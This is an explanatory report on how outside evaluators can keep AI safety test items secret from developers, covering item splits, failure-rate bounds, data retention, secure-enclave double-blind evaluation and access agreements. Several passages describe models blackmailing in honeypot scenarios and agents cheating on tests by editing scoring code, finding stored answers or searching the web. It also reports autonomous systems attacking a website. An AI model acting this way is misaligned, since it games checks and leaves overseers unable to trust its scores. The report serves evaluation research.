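The share of attacks a safeguard stops can be very misleading even when the attacks are new. If a safeguard stops 99% of independent new attempts, someone who makes 300 of them will very probably get through at least once, and a determined attacker will also learn from each failure. OpenAI advises evaluators to use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount within a stated budget. It says weaker attacks may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting.

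A fixed set of tests is still good for checking that old weaknesses haven't come back. The developer can have the whole set and run it on every version of the model. For a release decision, the evaluator needs people who are free to invent new attacks on the final version and who haven't told the developer what they plan to try.

### If the model gets safer, does it matter how?

A developer could reply that worrying about scores misses the point of testing. If training on the 300 scenarios makes the model behave better, people are safer, and an evaluator who refuses to share the scenarios is putting its test ahead of public safety.

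A developer is right to train directly on a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sensible when, for instance, one specific jailbreak works on a model. In that case, the behaviour in the test is all that needs fixing. But they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure that training on blackmail scenarios would leave in place.

OpenAI has evidence that training toward a test can also improve a model's behaviour outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is the best support for the developer's reply, because OpenAI looked for the improvement outside the tests. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training in other ways during the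 same period, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also came from real incidents, whereas most outside evaluators have to invent their scenarios.

Invented scenarios are more likely to teach the wrong lesson. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from computer games. A program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could tell from the program's score that it had not learned to seek the coin. A model trained on honeypots may similarly learn to avoid blackmail only when a story contains a conveniently discovered affair.

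The reply also overlooks how training affects the test. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on a test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic owned its honeypots and could have trained on similar scenarios freely, but it chose not to for the models after Haiku 4.5 and kept the honeypots to check other kinds of training. If a developer keeps a test out of its own training for this reason, it is hard to blame an outside evaluator for keeping its test out of training too.

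A developer can spoil a test by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic then found that it had reshuffled the puzzles and also trained on the public test part. Anthropic could still report a meaningful score because the organisation behind the puzzles had kept another set that the model hadn't trained on.

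Evidence that the training made the model safer therefore has to come from a measure that the training didn't use. A developer's measures can include the model's behaviour in actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with auditors who look for faults. An outside evaluator who tests before release has no data from actual use. If it gives the developer all 300 office scenarios to train on, it will need scenarios of a different kind to tell whether the training worked.

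## Choosing what to share and what to hold back

An evaluator that wants to give a developer some scenarios to work with and keep others for judging the model has to divide its test before anyone outside sees it. It also has to explain the test well enough for people to believe a score based on items they can't read.

### Publishing the design and hiding the items

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish a test's design but keep its content private. They cite the SAT, the American college entrance exam run by the College Board, as one model. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes what the exam covers, why it covers that, and how well the scores predict students' later grades. Outsiders can therefore debate the exam's quality without seeing the current questions.

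The published design would describe the 300 misuse attempts without revealing which attacks the developer should expect. It would list the crimes and languages the attempts cover, and explain who wrote them and how the evaluator decides that a reply is harmful. It would also give the evidence that a model with a poor score is more useful to criminals.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of incentives. In one, an employer announces that it will reward one of two tasks more heavily but doesn't say which, so the worker puts effort into both. This can work better than any open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which task comes easily. An evaluator could similarly announce that it will test hacking, fraud and biology without saying which will count most. In other models they cite, secrecy works less well. Companies can pool their results to work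 out what a fixed hidden test rewards, and hiding a standard can make the results less accurate if the tester doesn't know what the companies believe about it.

Truong and colleagues go too far in wanting to hide scoring thresholds as well. A developer can't infer any of the attacks from knowing that it needs 93% to pass, and a company whose release depends on the result ought to know the standard it has to meet.

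Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. Scale AI ranks models on unpublished questions in its SEAL leaderboards, so other researchers can't rerun the tests or look for wrong answers. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, so its questions may resemble material that some of them have bought. People who favour full openness would publish everything and constantly add new questions to stay ahead of contamination, which is reasonable for a test of arithmetic but not for one about pathogens.

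An independent review can find many of the mistakes without publication. Reviewers who work for neither the developer nor the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement, read a random sample of the held-out items, check the answers and repeat some of the scoring. They don't have to read everything, because if 5% of the items were faulty, a reviewer who read 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

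The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzles and games, has a panel of three academics. According to the foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, they review its scoring methods, data security and publication rules, but not every result. A safety evaluator should go further and have someone read the test items.

Evaluators can also make part of the evidence public. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping a held-out set private. Once evaluators stop using test items, they can publish the ones that aren't hazardous so that outsiders can judge how good the earlier tests were.

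### Splitting the items

Suppose the evaluator wants 300 misuse attempts for the result that counts, 60 for practice and 100 in reserve, or 460 in all. It can proceed as follows:

1. Publish the design. If the evaluator does this before it tests any model, nobody can accuse it of changing what the test measures to suit a result.
2. Write more items than the test needs, because reviewers will reject many of them. Scale AI kept only 1,205 of the 2,108 arithmetic problems its annotators wrote for GSM1k. At that rate, the evaluator has to write about 800 attempts to end up with 460.
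3. Sort the items by topic and difficulty, and assign them at random within each group. If there are 46 easy fraud attempts, six go into the practice set, 30 into the held-out set and ten into the reserve. Without the sorting, the practice set might turn out easier by chance. All rewordings of one attempt have to stay together, or the practice set will contain near copies of held-out items. (A few older models, run on the evaluator's own computers, give a rough measure of difficulty.)
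4. Release the practice set with its answers and scoring rules, and tell the developer whether it may train on them.
5. Seal the held-out set. The evaluator fixes the items, the scoring rule and the pass mark before the final model arrives. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited an item, to prove later that it altered nothing.
6. Schedule replacements in advance, for example a third of the items every year. The evaluator should run the old and new items on the same few models, so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a worse model.
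7. Retire exposed items. An item is exposed if it was in a transcript the developer received, if a copy turns up online, or if a developer has used up its attempts on the set. Retired items can go into the next practice set, and the evaluator replaces them from the reserve.

Evaluators also need separate items for tuning their own prompts and tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result. It calls this a rule of thumb and adds that the number of items usually matters more than the share. For a release decision, the larger share should go to the reported result, because the suggested split would leave an evaluator with 300 attempts only 60 to 90 for it.

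For tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, the Network refers evaluators to an example protocol by METR. The tasks are divided in the same way there. The evaluator improves the prompts, tools and software on development tasks, then scores the agent on separate test tasks.

The evaluator still has to judge which failures on the test tasks should count. If the software cut off half of the instructions, or the model refused a task it was able to do, the failure had nothing to do with ability, so the evaluator should fix the problem and run the task again. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical point, the failure should count even if a better prompt might have prevented it, because changing the prompt would mean tuning on the test tasks. The evaluator should record its reason for every rerun, because anyone who can choose which runs to discard can change the score.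 A developer that would prefer a low score on a capability test should have no part in that choice.

### How four organisations divide their tests

AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests, comes closest to the procedure above. It belongs to MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. After the official test, the developer gets an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard, but no list of the prompts its system failed. If the official grade differs greatly from the practice grade, MLCommons will help find out why.

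Developers can run the practice prompts on their own computers with an open-source grader, or online with the same private grader the official test uses. The online version gives them a good forecast without letting them train against a copy of the grader. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit companies from publishing practice results, so a company can't run the practice test 20 times and advertise the best score. MLCommons has also adopted a policy meant to give developers a practice test and notice before it includes their systems.

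The guidance on using the practice prompts is less clear. In *Technical Users*, MLCommons recommends them for "iterative in-house alignment", but it also asks developers not to train on them, because the practice score would then no longer predict the official one. A developer can follow both instructions by changing its model in other ways after each run, but if it does this often enough, the model will still overfit somewhat.

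The two pages also describe a free demonstration set of 1,200 prompts differently, one as a sample of the practice test and the other as a sample of the official test. The second description is presumably a mistake, since it would mean that a tenth of the hidden prompts were public, but an evaluator's documents should make clear which prompts are secret.

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its newest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), into three sets of small games that come without instructions. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, where some leakage is possible. The last 55 are for a prize competition, and only a few partners have them.

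ARC Prize Foundation warns companies that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated runs to improve their models. Its sponsors, which include AI labs, get no access to the private games. It releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, partly because old tasks gradually become exposed. Repeated scoring can also make a test less useful. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the organisers suspect about 10,000 scored runs over four years led to overfitting on an earlier hidden set.

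SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory questions, such as why an experiment with a virus has failed. In April 2026, SecureBio ran the 322-question version on an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, better than any of the human experts who had taken the test. A new version with 279 questions followed in July, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on the 107 that don't require images.

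For its tests in general, SecureBio keeps a held-out set that it shares with nobody and regularly compares scores on it with scores on the other items. Developers get only summary scores and may not train on any part of a test. For the tests SecureBio keeps private, they don't get the answers either. SecureBio also puts canary strings (unusual markers that are easy to search for) into its items to find leaked copies. Developers get much less to work with than they do from AILuminate. This makes sense for a test of dangerous knowledge, because a developer can find out that its model knows virology without seeing the pathogen questions, whereas it needs practice prompts to repair a safeguard.

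NIST has tested face recognition software for many years without showing companies the photographs. Truong and colleagues report that companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on its own data, which it often keeps secret even after publishing the results. It publishes detailed reports on error rates, including differences between demographic groups. Anyone may enter, and all entrants are tested on the same data. NIST's newer programme for AI models also uses hidden data, but its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, not safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns that with so few datasets, nobody should expect similar results on new data.

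| Test | What developers may see beforehand | What they learn afterwards | How the items change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12,000 practice prompts per language | Grades, overall and by hazard | With new versions of the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 public games | Published scores | New version of the test about once a year |
| SecureBio's tests | Never the held-out items; no answers to private tests | Summary scores | New version of the virology test in July 2026 |
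| NIST face recognition | None of the test data | Published reports | In periodic rounds of testing |

### How many items to hold back

When a model resists all 300 attempts, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for other numbers. If the true failure rate is p and the n items are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

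(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

A test of 3,000 items with no failures would therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If only 60 to 90 items remain after a split for tuning, a test with no failures supports only a claim of below 5% for 60 items or below 3.3% for 90. The rule works for capability tests too. If a model solves none of 300 independent hacking tasks, it can probably solve fewer than 1% of tasks like them.

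One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An evaluator that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% even after one failure needs about 470 held-out items, or about 630 after two.

AILuminate's hidden set of 12,000 prompts is large enough to support a strong claim. MLCommons gives its top grade, "Excellent", only if fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules, which allows at most 11 bad replies. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, however, an evaluator could accept no more than six. Each kind of hazard has only 1,000 prompts, so even a perfect result on fraud, for example, would show with 95% confidence only that the rate for that hazard is below 0.3%.

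The bound is much weaker when items are near-duplicates. Suppose the evaluator wrote 20 attempts and had a language model reword each of them 15 times to reach 300. If a model that resists one wording always resists the other 14, the evaluator has really run only 20 experiments, and a clean result supports a bound of about 14%, not 1%. Usually the wordings are only partly alike. If m items come from each template and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent items is roughly

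n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 15 wordings and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 items are worth about 79, and the bound rises to nearly 4%.

This limits what evaluators can gain from generating new items automatically, an inexpensive method that Truong and colleagues recommend as one way to keep a hidden test fresh. New wordings make it harder for a model to pass by remembering an old item, but they add little evidence that it resists other kinds of attack. An evaluator who can afford only 300 attempts should hire many writers rather than have one writer produce 3,000 variations.

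Scoring errors weaken the bound as well. If an automatic grader overlooks one harmful reply in five, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 items. However many items there are, the bound applies only to the kinds of attacks the evaluator sampled from.

### How different the held-out items should be

A random split produces two sets of the same kind and about the same difficulty, so a large gap between their scores is good evidence of memorisation. Comparing the scores can't reveal narrow training, such as Anthropic's training on lookalike scenarios, because that improves both.

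The ARC Prize Foundation had the same problem with its earlier puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the foundation's first two tests used private puzzles to prevent memorisation, but that newer reasoning models have made other forms of contamination possible. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the correct solutions and repeat this millions of times. If the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, the model will be well prepared for them even though the developer has never seen them.

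*ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that this has happened. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. The puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model must have learned these pairings from ARC material in its training data. That doesn't prove that Google trained for the test on purpose, and the Foundation leaves that question open.

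The Foundation therefore made the private games in its third test deliberately different from the public ones. The third test also has more than four private games for every public one, whereas the second had about ten public tasks for every private one. To check that two games were different enough, the developers asked whether one program could solve both while being at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. A safety evaluator could compare two scenarios more loosely by asking whether one simple rule, such as "refuse anything presented as a film script", would deal with both.

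Preparation can carry over unevenly from some games to others. In one experiment, the Foundation hired researchers to write software that would help models play, and showed the researchers only three of the public games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a version of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such software doesn't carry over to unseen games. Since neither game was among the three, the result better supports the conclusion that the software carries over to some unseen games and not to others. A held-out set containing only games like the first would have made the program look far more useful than it was.

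If the held-out items are made different from the public ones, a gap between the two scores may only mean that one set is harder. The ARC Prize Foundation's own accounts conflict on which set that is. Its April 2026 paper describes the public games as intentionally easier than the private ones, but the Foundation now calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones and allows the two scores to differ by up to 15 points. With difficulty this uncertain, a moderate gap reveals little about overfitting.

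The Foundation's purpose also differs from a safety evaluator's. It tests how well models cope with something unfamiliar, so it regards any special preparation for its games as a distortion. A safety evaluator wants developers to prepare their models for fraud and hacking requests, and objects only if the protection works just on requests written in the style of the test.

A safety evaluator should therefore hold back two sets. The first comes from the random split and detects memorisation. Different writers should produce the second, using languages, settings and attack methods that don't appear in the practice set. The published design should still list all of these, so that a developer who has practised only in English knows the test may include Swahili.

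To interpret results on the second held-out set, the evaluator can run both held-out sets on older models whose developers never had the practice set. If the older models do about equally well on both, but the new model does much better on the first, the new model's training was probably too narrow. The second set can be smaller, but the 3/n rule applies to it separately, so 100 items without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate on the new kinds of attack is below 3%.

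## Running a held-out test without exposing it

A held-out set is secret only until the evaluator runs it. Evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through an API, which sends their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer may log them. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the model has to process each prompt in plain text. An evaluator who allows three attempts on the same held-out set is assuming that the first attempt didn't expose it.

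### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, ask what the developer and the evaluator each want to hide and what each needs from the other. The two have a privacy problem if one needs something the other wants to hide, and a mutual privacy problem if this is true in both directions.

Suppose an evaluator wants to ask secret questions about pathogens to a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The developer doesn't want that version to leave its servers, since anyone who stole it could use it without restrictions. The developer also wants to check that the evaluator sticks to what they agreed, but if it did this by watching the test, it would see the questions.

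When testing is voluntary, the developer usually gets what it wants. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could go too far the other way by forcing developers to hand over models that evaluators can't protect.

They think evaluators may have to hide their methods as well as their items, and give Volkswagen as an example. Software in the company's cars detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests. Volkswagen could write this software because it knew the test procedure in detail. But the details it used are closer to test items than to a test's design. A regulator could have published what it measured and why, and still varied the speeds and running times between tests.

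Hiding the test from the developer limits how much the developer can help the evaluators. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. The evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence is worth it.

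### Who has to trust whom

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to promise not to train on the items. The evaluator then has to trust both the developer's honesty and its data handling, because a copy in a log can end up in a training set by accident. Anthropic, for example, accidentally trained on public ARC puzzles. Staff could also read the items and write similar ones, unless the promise forbids that too.

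Zero data retention means that the developer deletes prompts and replies as soon as it has processed them. This removes the copy that could be exposed by accident, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer to delete it, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could check. A developer that promises zero data retention might also keep error reports or safety alerts that quote the deleted prompts.

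*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts and zero-retention systems may not be enough to prevent accidental leaks. It cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. But that study looked at public benchmarks, and the paper gives no example of a private test that leaked from a developer's servers under zero retention. The risk is plausible, but nobody seems to know how large it is.

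A developer could also let a few of its own staff run the test and bar them from sharing it with the people who train the model. These staff could fix a broken setup faster than any outsider. But the evaluator has to trust them to keep the test secret, even though they work for the same company as the training team and may later join that team. A record of who opened the files would help, provided the evaluator can inspect it and the staff can't alter it.

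If the model runs on the evaluator's computers, the developer has to trust the evaluator. This is easy for a model with downloadable weights, which the evaluator can run without asking. For other models, the developer would risk its most valuable property, the weights, on the evaluator's security. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that a test could stay secret.

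A neutral host could hold both the model and the test, run the test and report the result. This needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the host's honesty and security. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control. The host would also have to match the developer's own security for the weights, which few organisations could do.

Cryptography could in principle replace some of this trust, though secure hardware has made more progress. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. However, Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposals they reviewed all protect the model and assume that the developer sees the whole test. They knew of no method that could prove to an evaluator that an API keeps no logs.

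### The ARC Prize and Anthropic's 30-day rule

The ARC Prize Foundation runs its semi-private tasks through companies' APIs and depends on zero-data-retention agreements, which it requires from every provider whose models it tests. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering such terms for its most capable models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from 9 June the company would keep all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. The rule covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a spying campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless.

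The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under this rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. In July it tested another Anthropic model, Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores of 97.5% and 90.4% on the semi-private parts of the foundation's first two tests. The rule presumably didn't apply to Opus 5, since Anthropic had left its other models' terms unchanged.

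By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flagged possible harm, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

These limits leave only a small risk for a set of abstract puzzles. The risk is greater for a safety evaluator, because 300 misuse attempts look like real misuse. The automatic system is likely to flag many of them, so Anthropic's reviewers could read the items that the evaluator most wants to hide, and the company could keep them for longer than 30 days. An evaluator who rewords each attempt 15 times would also resemble the attacker in Anthropic's example.

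Anthropic dropped the data retention rule within three months, mainly because of its business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't use the models under the rule, and that Microsoft restricted them internally. After talking to more than 100 companies, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data needed for monitoring in the customer's own cloud account. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic also said it had never wanted the data for training.

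ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, dated 9 November 2026. Anthropic had presumably agreed to zero retention by then, given the foundation's policy.

The new system might suit evaluators well. Willing reports that customers can use their own encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity, so an evaluator's test items could stay in its own account. But the model would still run outside the evaluator's control, so the evaluator would have to trust that nothing else on those servers keeps a copy of them. OpenAI announced a similar system in August.

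The dispute showed that a developer can change its retention terms for a new model whenever it likes. An evaluator that has planned years of testing around zero retention should have another way to run its held-out set.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class.

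The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that not even the computer's owner should be able to look into. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The chip also has its own secret key, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer to find out whether the enclave is running the agreed software.

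OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and any code of its own.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
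4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to practise on. (An evaluator could use its practice set for this.)
5. Both upload their real material through encrypted connections.
6. Each reads the other's code. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, as long as a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
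7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had already released. The enclave ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's own cloud. In the first test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons keeps for AILuminate, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its own staff judged. In the second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

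OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. Isaac and colleagues also write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

The technical report is more cautious. Rewriting the model's code to use only public software libraries would have taken Google a great deal of work, so nobody outside Google could check all of the code. This left the safeguard in step 6 incomplete, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because building it requires private keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the report that was supposed to show what the enclave was running.

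An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire against its users. Here the cloud company was also the developer whose model was being tested, so AVERI was relying on Google in three roles. Still, prompts sent through an ordinary API can end up in a log by accident, while in the pilot somebody would probably have had to break the protection on purpose. The arrangement therefore protects well against accidents but less well against a developer determined to cheat. An evaluator worried about cheating could insist on using another company's cloud and having the fingerprints checked independently.

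Neither the technical report nor the two organisations' announcements disclose the model's score or how many prompts it received. The pilot showed that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets on both sides, but it gives no new information about the model's safety.

An earlier trial used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tried the method in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The UK researchers could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want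 to hide.

Legal agreements and code review are still the main obstacle. The enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues say the agreements and review take far more effort. An evaluator with only a few days for testing before release can't wait until the model arrives to start negotiating. The evaluator and developer would need to approve the code in advance with an earlier version of the model, then change only the weights.

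The largest models also need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of enclaves, and the report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. A test of hacking skills would presumably also have to run its target computers inside the protected area. For now, the method suits a fixed list of prompts much better than a long task with many tools.

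In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the weights, so it also needs a way to confirm that the developer supplied the model it intends to release. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about it, and hope that cryptography will eventually prove that the tested and released versions match. An enclave could help by publishing a fingerprint of the weights it received, though someone would still have to check it against the released model.

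### Answers found during a run

Hiding the test items from the developer doesn't stop the model from finding answers during the test. Agents that can run programs or browse the web have many ways to do this.

NIST collected several cases of models cheating on tests in 2025. METR saw models change the code that scored them or find the stored answer used to check their work. Scale AI found models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents searched a project's change history and found information about later versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

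NIST counts all of these as cheating because the model solved the task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not it broke a rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. The score then no longer measures the intended skill. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that attempts the task as intended will score lower than one that takes the shortcut.

Keeping the items private prevents only some of this. A model can't look up the answer to an unpublished question, but it may find the source the question came from. If an evaluator builds a secret hacking task around a published software flaw, an explanation of the flaw is probably online. Secrecy also doesn't make it harder for a model to find an answer stored in the test itself.

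Web access can also leak the test. A model that can't answer a question may paste part of it into a search engine, whose operator then has a copy. ARC Prize Foundation leaves web search off for this reason. A secure enclave also blocks unrestricted web access, so it prevents both kinds of leak, but it only works for tests that don't need the web.

Some capability tests have to give the model information from the internet, because a real criminal would have it and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. The evaluator can provide saved copies of useful pages instead of the live web, and remove those that contain an answer. If the evaluator allows live access, it should write new items instead of adapting published ones, record every page the model opens, and treat any item that appeared in a search as exposed.

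The evaluator should also delete later versions from the history of any code it supplies, and keep answers and scoring programs on a machine the model can't reach. It can also include a few tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered well-known benchmarks in this way. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If a model passes even one such task in a held-out set, the evaluator should read the transcripts of all the other tasks before trusting the score.

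## What an access agreement should say

An evaluator usually needs the developer's help to keep a held-out test set secret. The developer has to switch off its logs, freeze the version it submits and keep its training team away from the test, and the evaluator can count on this only if the contract requires it. The agreements that companies and evaluators made public in autumn 2026 are of limited use as templates because they mainly cover what the evaluator may see inside the company and what it may publish, and say much less about what the developer may do with the evaluator's tests.

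### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders more access in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could ask for redactions.

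Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks.

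On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four evaluators for its pilots.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
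| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring later | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI approves beforehand, get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read some of OpenAI's private alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs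 and provides devices and desks.

Transluce may also run some of its own tests on these models. The published terms don't mention whether OpenAI may read those tests, log them or train on them. Since the team will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, the company could probably see a good deal unless the full contract prevents it. METR's staff at Anthropic have the same problem with their laptops. An embedded evaluator learns far more about the model but has more trouble hiding a test from the developer.

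### The dispute over OpenAI's pilots

Critics have mostly complained that the evaluators get too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx wants interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

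OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The evaluators' own statements support the critics. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but agrees that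 they fall short of Altman's promise.

Better access to Slack and staff would help evaluators find faults, but it wouldn't stop a developer from training on the evaluators' tests. An agreement that grants everything Von Arx asks for would still need separate clauses on such training.

### When the developer wrote the test

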